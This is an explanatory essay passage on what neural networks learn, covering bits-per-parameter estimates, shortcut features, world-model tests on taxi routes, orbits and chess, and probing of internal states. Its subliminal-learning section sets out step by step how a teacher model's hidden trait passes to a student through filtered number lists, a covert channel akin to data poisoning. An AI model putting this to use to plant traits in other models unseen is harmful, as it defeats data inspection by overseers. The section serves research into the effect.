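Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, give another widely used figure, 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They count facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) in controlled datasets. If a country's capital could be any of 1,024 equally likely cities, knowing it counts as 10 bits, however many sentences in the training data repeat it. They report that the figure holds even when each parameter is stored in 8 bits, and that the models can use the knowledge flexibly in other tasks, which is not required for reciting a random sequence.

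| Source | What counts as a bit | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | A bit saved on a random training sequence | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | The same, divided by the adapter's parameters only | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | A bit of knowledge about which fact is true | 2 |
| Donoway and colleagues | A bit of EDL, at the point where adapters fall behind | 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation, more than 1 for teaching |

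Even the same method gives different results for different networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-sequence method with another family of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter.

As with random labels, EDL and memorised bits can differ completely for the same training run. The random sequences that an adapter memorises add nothing to EDL. Conversely, the Wikipedia model needed 1,165 bits for a random sequence before training, because it predicted ordinary text. Reducing this to 704 bits can add a great deal to EDL, even though the model has memorised nothing by the method of Tan and colleagues.

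Donoway and colleagues explain the adapter thresholds by saying that performance suffers when a task needs more information than the adapter can hold. This is plausible for teaching, where the threshold is of the same order as the measured capacity, but doubtful for elicitation. In elicitation, an adapter with 100,000 parameters would fall behind at 1,000 to 10,000 bits, although adapters of this kind can store at least 200,000 random bits, so it is very unlikely to have run out of capacity. Perhaps a small adapter can't make the particular changes that elicit the ability, however many bits those changes take.

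### Numbers that pass on a love of cats

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a case where training data change a model in a way that their content gives no reason to expect. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
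2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect also occurs without language. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a teacher network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in this task. A student with the same starting parameters trains only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. It becomes better at recognising digits without ever seeing a digit, a label or the teacher's answers.

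A model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, shows how this can happen. Suppose its tendency to write the number 7 is *u* + *v*, and its preference for cats is *u*. Both parameters start at 0. The teacher's *u* then rises to 1, which increases both its preference for cats and its tendency to write 7s. The student is trained only to write 7s as often as the teacher. Gradient descent changes *u* and *v* equally, since both affect the 7s equally, and stops when each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats. If another student's tendency to write 7s depended on *v* and a third parameter instead, it would learn to write 7s just as often without any change in its preference for cats.

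The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the teacher's small change from the shared starting parameters, and let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output the student copies. With squared error and a small learning rate η, the student's first step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Its dot product with the teacher's change is

Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, whatever inputs it trains on. The argument covers only a small step from a shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing in it guarantees that the alignment lasts through a full training run.

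In language models, much of the effect seems to come from one direction in the internal states. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's states, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's states while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift along the direction it had learned removed over half of the effect.

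In the comparison between models, adding a model's own trait vector reduced its code length for numbers the same model wrote when it had that trait. Moving towards a trait is therefore one way for the Qwen model to predict its teacher's numbers better. But adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo increased its code length for Qwen's numbers.

### How far it depends on the learner

Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With Qwen's standard system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%. The effect was strongest at middle ranks of the LoRA adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they call it an artefact of LoRA.

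Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in a small Pythia model a preference can still pass from teacher to student under full fine-tuning with the simplest form of gradient descent. They also found that starting teacher and student from the same model helps greatly but isn't strictly necessary, contrary to the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). With a shared start, the student ended with a stronger preference than every control student in 97% of Pythia runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

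Part of the reason may be that the numbers contain a fairly simple signal. Tang and colleagues recorded how often the teacher began a reply with each number. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. These lists kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with instruction-trained models, similar changes mostly destroyed the effect.

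The numbers carry information about the teacher in Dretske's sense, or at least in a looser statistical version of it. Someone who knew the teacher's habits could infer from the frequencies that it probably had the cat instruction. But a list of numbers doesn't mean that cats are lovable, and it doesn't acquire that meaning because training on it changes a particular network. The list's meaning, if it has any, is the same for every reader, while its effect on a learner depends on how the learner's parameters connect numbers with animals. Two students can therefore train on identical data, save similar numbers of bits on new lists, and still give different answers about cats. EDL measured on the lists would not reveal this difference, which appears only in answers to other questions.

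The student may not end up with the trait its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much each teacher's numbers raised the log-probability of many traits in the student, and found that another trait sometimes gained more than the teacher's own. This is easier to explain if training pushes the student's parameters in a direction that affects several traits at once than if the numbers are a coded message about the teacher's favourite.

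It is also unclear what a student has acquired when it does give the expected answer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) observes that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't distinguish a student that has come to prefer owls from one in which the concept of an owl has just become more active. Either change would make the student more likely to answer "owl".

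## Tests under changed conditions

In ordinary training too, when two features of the input usually occur together, data from a single source can fail to show which one a model has learned to use. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of water birds from those of land birds, and nearly every water bird in the collection is on water. Its answers could depend on the bird or just on the water in the background.

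Held-out photographs from the same collection may not show whether a model recognises birds or detects water. If the background matched the bird in every photograph, a bird recogniser and a water detector could have exactly the same loss, however many photographs we tested. If the background matched in 95% of them, a perfect water detector would score 95%, and a slightly imperfect bird recogniser might too.

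Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. To detect one, we have to change the source so that the two explanations of the network's success lead to different answers, for instance by photographing ducks on lawns, where a water detector would fail. Many other changes don't separate the explanations. Photographs of ducks on ponds at dusk may be new to the network, but a water detector would still get them right. Asking the weekday models about day 400 worked because the table and the remainder rule give different answers for that day.

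### When a shortcut is the cheapest explanation

Tom Marty and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat the choice between such features as a compression problem. As in the definition of epiplexity, the cost of each candidate is the length of the model plus the code length of the data under it, but here there is no time limit. If describing a model takes *L* bits, the expected total for *N* labels is

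total = *L* + *N* × (entropy of a label given its input + the model's excess)

The entropy is the same for every model, so the model that gives the shortest total description is the one with the smallest *L* + *N* × excess. For a given model, *L* is fixed, while *N* × excess grows with the amount of data.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.5 bits per label, while a rule takes 600 bits and has an excess of 0.1. With 500 labels, the shortcut costs 350 bits and the rule 650. The two cost the same when

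100 + 0.5*N* = 600 + 0.1*N*

which gives *N* = 500/0.4 = 1,250. With more labels than that, the rule is cheaper. In general, the switch comes at the extra bits needed to describe the better model, divided by the bits it saves per label.

A third model takes 2,600 bits to describe and has no excess, because it also uses details specific to the places where the training data came from.

| Labels | Shortcut | Rule | Rule with local details | Cheapest |
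|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 650 | 2,600 | Shortcut |
| 1,250 | 725 | 725 | 2,600 | Shortcut and rule tie |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 2,600 | Rule |
| 20,000 | 10,100 | 2,600 | 2,600 | The last two tie |
| 50,000 | 25,100 | 5,600 | 2,600 | Rule with local details |

If only the plain rule works in new places, a learner that always picks the model giving the shortest total description of model and labels will be reliable there only when it has between 1,250 and 20,000 labels. With fewer labels it picks the shortcut, and with more it picks a model that includes the local details.

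The description length depends on the learner, as EDL does. If earlier training shortened the rule's description from 600 bits to 200, the rule would overtake the shortcut after 250 labels. Marty and colleagues suggest this is one reason pretraining helps.

### Coloured digits

Real networks don't explicitly search for the cheapest description, so Marty and colleagues tested whether they behave as if they did. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The images came in two groups, and each image could contain three cues:

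- **Shape:** the digit itself.
- **Colour:** in one group, red meant 5 or more and green meant less than 5. In the other group the colours were reversed.
- **Watermark:** a column of 32 pixels at the right-hand edge, copied from a bank of random patterns that belonged to the image's group.

A watermark alone gives no information about the label, but it identifies the group, and the group determines how to read the colour.

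The first scenario had no watermarks, and three quarters of the images belonged to one group. Colour alone could therefore give the right answer 75% of the time, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Shape leaves no uncertainty, but networks need many more examples to learn it. The theory predicts that networks trained on little data will use colour and those trained on more will use shape.

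In the second scenario the two groups were the same size, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, which limits shape to 85% accuracy and leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. But they coloured each digit to match its label after the flipping, so a network that could identify the group from the watermark could get every label right, including the flipped ones, once it had memorised 100 patterns. This time the theory predicts that more data will make networks less robust, because they'll switch from shape to watermarks, which don't help with a group they haven't seen.

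To estimate the description length of each cue, the researchers shuffled all the other cues, trained networks on the resulting data, and used the loss-curve estimate described earlier. They then trained small networks from scratch on ordinary datasets of many sizes. To find which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for the switch had a correlation of 0.976, and the two were also close in absolute terms. Networks gave up colour sooner when it was noisier. They kept using shape for longer when there were more watermarks to memorise. In the second scenario, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks turned to the watermarks. Someone who saw only held-out accuracy would probably have thought the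 networks were simply getting better. (An accuracy above 85% would give them away, but only to someone who knew how many labels had been flipped.)

The networks' behaviour differed from the theory in one respect. In the theory, an ideal compressor switches from one cue to another at a single dataset size, but the networks switched gradually and used both cues for a while. The theory left out such mixtures because the researchers had compared only candidate models that used separate sets of cues.

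The high correlation is also a little less surprising than it looks, because the theory uses how quickly similar networks learn each cue alone to predict when networks will switch between cues. The prediction could still have failed, since a network might have stuck with whatever it learned first. But the theory doesn't show in advance which features of a new problem will be easy to learn. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can protect robustness. This is true in the second scenario, but in the first it has the opposite effect, and someone with a real dataset usually doesn't know which scenario applies.

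### Routes through Manhattan

Shortcuts are features of single inputs, but a similar problem arises when researchers ask whether a model has learned the structure behind a whole set of sequences, such as a map or the rules of a game. A common test is whether the model's next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how weak this test can be. One example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the game so far and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

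Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street map as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on sequences that gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third on random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, 96–99% of the models' routes were valid. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

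Vafa and colleagues then ran two tests that a traveller with a map should pass. In the first, they took two different routes to the same intersection, both on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after either route, since the streets don't depend on how the taxi got there. The three models treated the routes as equivalent in only 10%, 5% and 50% of cases respectively.

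In the second test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue the route from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Nearly shortest routes | Random wanderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
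| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first two models had evidently learned to produce good routes without learning a map they could use after a wrong turn. The third was trained on far more data than the first, about 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million, but this probably doesn't fully explain why it handled detours better. The second model was as large as the third and was trained on 1.7 billion tokens, yet it did even worse than the first. A more likely reason is that a route with random detours looks a lot like the random wandering the third model was trained on. Although the third model could cope with detours, it still treated two routes to the same place as different half the time.

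### A planet's path without its force

Detours change the inputs but not the task. Keyon Vafa, two of his earlier co-authors and Peter Chang changed the task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the study whose network predicted orbits well but gave a nonsensical law of force. They reasoned that the way a model generalises from a few examples reveals its assumptions. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses of its bodies and their relative positions and velocities. A model that has learned to describe orbits in these terms should easily learn to predict new quantities that depend on them.

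The test had four steps:

1. Train a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict positions in 10 million simulated solar systems.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the label is a simple function of the Newtonian state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
4. Check whether new inputs with similar states get similar answers from the copies, and whether inputs with different states get different ones.

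The transformer's predictions on its original task accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move. But the fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*. They used a program to search for a short formula that fitted the predictions in each of five samples. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the forces predicted by a very simple predictor that received the true state.

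Finding a different formula for each of the five samples supports the claim that the transformer had no compact law of force, but it doesn't establish the paper's further claim that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples were random selections of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned model on the same test set. If those predictions follow no simple formula, a search for simple formulas will probably return a different bad fit each time.

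The comparison with the simple predictor also wasn't quite fair. By Newton's laws, a planet's acceleration *a* around a star of mass *M* satisfies

*m* × *a* = *GmM*/*r*²

A light planet's mass *m* cancels, so it doesn't affect the planet's path. The transformer was given only positions, from which *m* can't be inferred, while the simple predictor was also given *m*. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the search still returned a wrong law, *m*₁/*e*ʳ. The missing mass therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure.

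Such models may instead have learned to group together situations in which the same next steps are legal. The researchers tested this with moves left and right along a line of five positions, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. A transformer fine-tuned on new tasks was somewhat worse at telling apart positions with the same legal moves (a score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect) than positions with different ones (0.71).

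Pretraining can still help a model that scores low on this kind of test. For the board game Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no better than an untrained one at giving equivalent positions the same answer, and worse at distinguishing different positions. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to identify which player had more pieces, the pretrained one got 96% right and the untrained one 75%. That task had much more training data than the 100-example datasets, so pretraining may have left the model with something useful that 100 examples were too few to bring out.

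### Changing how the orbit model trains

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how the model's input was encoded. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token started with its own random list of numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. This inaccuracy makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

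In tests on simple waves, the error in the learned layout was roughly proportional to *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15, where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good layout. Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then build up when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct for such errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best version with bins at every amount of data tested.

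These changes weren't enough for the network to track forces precisely without the two-position limit described earlier. There is a simple reason why that limit should help. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, whereas one given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the ellipse. Two positions were enough because Liu and colleagues gave every system the same star, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original study the stars had different masses, and a network would need at least a third position to determine the strength of the star's pull.

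Liu and colleagues looked for forces in the network's internal states but didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. They expect a network that has learned the force law to do better on unfamiliar orbits, but they call this speculation. In their reply, they make a good case that the training set-up affects which quantities a network represents, but they don't show that their network would have passed the fine-tuning test, which the original network failed.

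In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) again tested what models can do. They still trained transformers to predict tokens, but gave some of them extra training targets, such as the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Given 32 frames of an orbit, each model generated the next 128 from its own predictions. Training on angular momentum improved these forecasts, although the models didn't use that extra output when forecasting. In general, however, predicting a physical quantity more accurately didn't guarantee better long-range forecasts.

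They also gave each model 25 known forces per orbit and tested it on 424 other points, then reused the fitted model on orbits with a different shape or a heavier or lighter star. One kind of extra target used only positions and trained the model to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved. In some versions of the model, this improved the predicted direction of the force on the changed orbits. This gain is more interesting than one from training on forces or angular momentum, because those targets already include some of the physics from the simulator. But the changed orbit shapes were within the range the models had trained on, so this part of the test differed less from training than it sounds.

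### Chess with the board first

A harder training task can also lead to better transfer. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, written either in the usual order, with the moves before the final position of the pieces, or with the final position first.

To a predictor with unlimited computing power, the two orders contain the same information. The moves determine the final board, so

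H(moves) = H(board) + H(moves given the board)

The moves-first and board-first orders are very different for a limited predictor. Working out the board from the moves only requires applying each move in turn, while working out how a game might have reached a given position is much harder. With enough computing power, the board-first order gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, the measure of how much structure a limited learner extracts from the data. With very small computing budgets the difference disappeared, perhaps because the models were learning only simple statistics that both orders share.

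The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did about equally well at solving difficult chess puzzles. The board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, a task that involved sorting positions into nine classes based on scores from the chess program Stockfish.

Finzi and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the board-first order forces a model to develop richer representations of the board. However, they measured only loss, epiplexity and performance on the new tasks. They inferred the richer representations from the transfer result, without examining the models' internal states.

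At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. In the evaluation task, the text gave a board, then a separator, then the answer. The board-first model had been trained throughout to predict what comes after a board and a separator. In the moves-first model's training texts, the board came last, so that model was never trained to predict anything after it. It may have represented positions just as well but had less training in answering questions about them.

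The puzzle results are some evidence against this explanation. The puzzles were written as moves, which should have favored the moves-first model, but the board-first model did equally well. To separate the two explanations, one could train a third model on boards followed by moves from a different game. It would get the same practice with the format but learn nothing about how boards and moves are related. If it evaluated positions as well as the board-first model, the format would be enough to explain the advantage.

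### What a success or a failure supports

When a model succeeds under changed conditions, we can rule out any mechanism that would have failed there. A network that still recognises ducks on lawns isn't just detecting water. But we can't tell from a model's success which of the remaining mechanisms the model uses. A weekday model that gets day 400 right might be using remainders or a table with 730 rows. The other test found no consistent map in the Manhattan model that handled detours.

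Success also means less if the model was trained much further on the new task. Each label in the chess evaluation task can carry up to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so 50,000 labels can carry up to about 158,000 bits, which is more than enough for fine-tuning to have taught the model something new. Finzi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving both models the same labels. Any difference between the models must then come from their earlier training or from chance, even if it isn't clear what the difference consists of.

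Failure is harder to interpret, because a model adapted in a particular way may have the information and still not apply the regularity under the test conditions. In the coloured-digit experiment, a network near the switch from colour to shape loses accuracy when the colours change, although it has already learned a good deal about shape.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* contains an even clearer example. The researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them. They asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formula search didn't find Newton's law from any model's answers. All three models could have stated the law if asked, but they either didn't recognise that it applied or didn't carry out the calculation.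 These were the leading models of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

This distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to rely on a model in the new conditions, because a law that the model encodes but doesn't apply won't improve its answers. But it matters a great deal for deciding what the model has learned. The orbit transformer couldn't be asked to state a law, so its failure doesn't show whether it had no information about forces or had some that the fine-tuning didn't bring out.

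## Probes: what can be read from internal states

The orbit transformer couldn't report what it had learned about forces, but researchers can look for such information in a network's internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor trained to read a chosen property from those states. Suppose we want to know whether a language model keeps track of parts of speech, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. There are three steps:

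1. Run the model on sentences whose words linguists have already tagged, and save the internal state at each word. The model's parameters stay fixed.
2. Train the probe to predict each word's tag from its saved state alone.
3. Test the probe on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *A*, adds a list of constants *b*, and turns the results into a probability for each tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained such a probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has a layer of word embeddings (one fixed list of numbers per word) and two further layers that take context into account. The probe chose the right tag out of 45 for 97.2% of words when it was applied to the first of these contextual layers.

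That figure measures how well a linear predictor trained on this much data can recover the tag. It doesn't show that the tag is recoverable because of ELMo's training. When Hewitt and Liang replaced the contextual layers with an untrained network, the probe's accuracy was still 96.3%, largely because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

### A network that loses nothing

One way to make the question more precise is to ask how much mutual information there is between the states and the tags. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probes estimate this quantity. A probe's average code length can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about the tag once the state is known, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. They therefore recommend using the best probe researchers can train.

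But this approach leads to an awkward result. If every sentence gives the network a different set of states, the states determine the sentence, so in principle someone could convert them back. Then

I(tag; sentence) ≥ I(tag; states) ≥ I(tag; sentence recovered from the states) = I(tag; sentence)

Both inequalities hold because no calculation can add information about the tag. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The states therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw sentence does, whatever the network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing with a perfect probe would teach us only about the language, not the network.

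Networks seem to keep all the information in their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never give the same state at the last token in standard transformer language models. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is a smooth function of the parameters, of a type that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because at least one parameter setting gives the two prompts different states. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of landing in the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent can't move them into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no pair with the same state.

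The theorem covers untrained networks as well as trained ones, so mutual information can't show what training added. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. That is correct for Shannon information, but the same reasoning guarantees that some probe could succeed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that there is a single right answer and the difficulty is in computing it. The states are like the encrypted letters described earlier, which contain the plan of attack but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

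Even the experiments by Pimentel and colleagues depended on how hard the information was to extract. In theory, BERT's states must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as simple word embeddings that ignore context. For Turkish, however, the estimate from BERT was 0.13 bits lower because the probes had limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work properly define "ease of extraction".

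### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang had noticed a form of this problem a year earlier. They wanted to know how much a probe could learn by itself, so they gave it a control task. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

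The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the larger probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, its 0.1-point gain in accuracy on real tags is very weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6.

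A probe with low selectivity can memorise, but it may not have done so on the real task. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why probes should be penalised for memorising, since learning a language includes memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the states hold no information about the random tags. They do hold such information, because they identify the word, and the word determines its random tag.

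Researchers still use control tasks, which are more convincing when designed to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another run) will lead to success. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

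### Charging the probe for what it learns

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the states. One of their codes is the prequential code described earlier, with the probe as the learner and the labels sent in blocks. The first block has no trained probe to code it, so its *t* labels cost log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. If *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks,

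code length = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1, given their states)

A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well needs more bits to encode the early blocks. Voita and Titov also tried a code that sends the probe's parameters directly, and got similar results.

Measuring code length corrected a misleading accuracy result. On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), because some real tags depend on context and the random ones never do. But sending the random tags took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

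Measuring code length also made the effect of training easier to see. On another set of sentences, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first contextual layer with a version with random weights above the word embeddings. The accuracies were fairly close, at 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one, but the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

In the remainder model, two layers can have the same accuracy but different code lengths. Suppose one layer copies the day number and a later one holds the remainder after division by 7. The probe starts by giving every weekday a probability of 1/7. When a state first appears, the probe stores its weekday, and it gives that weekday a probability of 0.9 each time the state appears again. We train the probe on 5,000 days drawn at random from the year, which will almost certainly include all 365.

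| | Layer with the day number | Layer with the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Different states to learn | 365 | 7 |
| Final accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Bits for the first sight of each state | 1,025 | 20 |
| Bits for all the other labels | 705 | 759 |
| Total code length | About 1,729 bits | About 779 bits |

The finished probe would need 760 bits to encode 5,000 new labels from either layer. Subtracting this from each layer's total leaves an excess description length of about 970 bits for the day-number layer and 19 for the remainder layer. These match the earlier figures for the table learner and the rule learner, because the probe on the day-number layer has to learn the whole table, whereas the network has already done the division in the remainder layer.

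So the probe needs far fewer bits to learn the weekday from the remainder layer, although both layers carry the same 2.81 bits about it. This is only true for this kind of probe, since one that could already divide by 7 would need 779 bits for either layer. The gap also stays at about 950 bits however many labels we send, so with 5 million labels it would be a tiny fraction of the total. A ratio of code lengths therefore means little without the size of the dataset.

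Similarly, the probe's accuracy on ELMo's first and second contextual layers was 97.5% and 97.3%, and a different random seed could reverse the order. The code lengths were 96,000 and 115,000 bits, and their order didn't change with the seed.

### What the layer adds to the word

A layer may also do poorly under a probe because it has dropped information that is available elsewhere. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. Because unusual uses are rare, a probe would do worse on this layer than on plain word embeddings, even though the layer holds exactly the information that context adds.

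Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe the baseline too. They train one probe on the word embedding *B* with a row of zeros where the state would go, and another on *B* together with the state. The difference in average code length on new labels is the conditional V-information, which adds a baseline to the V-information defined earlier:

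I_V(state → property, given *B*) = H_V(property given *B*) − H_V(property given *B* and the state)

With linear probes and detailed part-of-speech tags, subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first contextual layer and 0.16 for its second. The conditional method gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the information the second layer seemed to lack was therefore already in the word embedding. In RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the deeper layers, but the part that the word embedding didn't supply persisted much deeper into the network.

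ELMo is a useful test case because researchers have applied all these methods to it and got different results about which layer is better for parts of speech.

| Measure | First contextual layer | Second contextual layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 points | 31.4 points |
| Code length, larger probe (Voita and Titov) | 96,000 bits | 115,000 bits |
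| Conditional V-information, linear probe (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.21 bits per label | 0.20 bits per label |

The measures disagree because they measure different things. Selectivity is higher for the second layer because words are harder to identify there, which makes random tags harder to memorise. Code length takes into account how hard the probe is to train. V-information doesn't, because it is defined by the best probe in the family, so with lookup probes the two weekday layers would get the same score.

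Code length can measure how many bits a model saves on new data. Description-length probing and conditional probing apply it to the model's internal states, measuring how many bits those states save a chosen probe in encoding the labels. The results therefore depend on the probe. The only measure of a layer's information about grammar that doesn't is Shannon information, which is the same for every layer that loses nothing. To find out what training added, the most useful comparison is probably between a trained network and an untrained one, using the same probe and labels.

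### Readable but perhaps unused

A property can be easy to read from a network even when it didn't help with the task the network was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present, with chance accuracy at 50%. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

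Much of the information about tense came from word embeddings pretrained by other researchers. When the embeddings started out random, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it still differed little between the two kinds of training.

In an artificial task with no connection to language, the network had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Half the strings also had a *c* inserted at a random later position, which made no difference to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* far more often than chance. The probe did worse when the network had smaller internal states, perhaps because smaller states retain less information that is irrelevant to the task.

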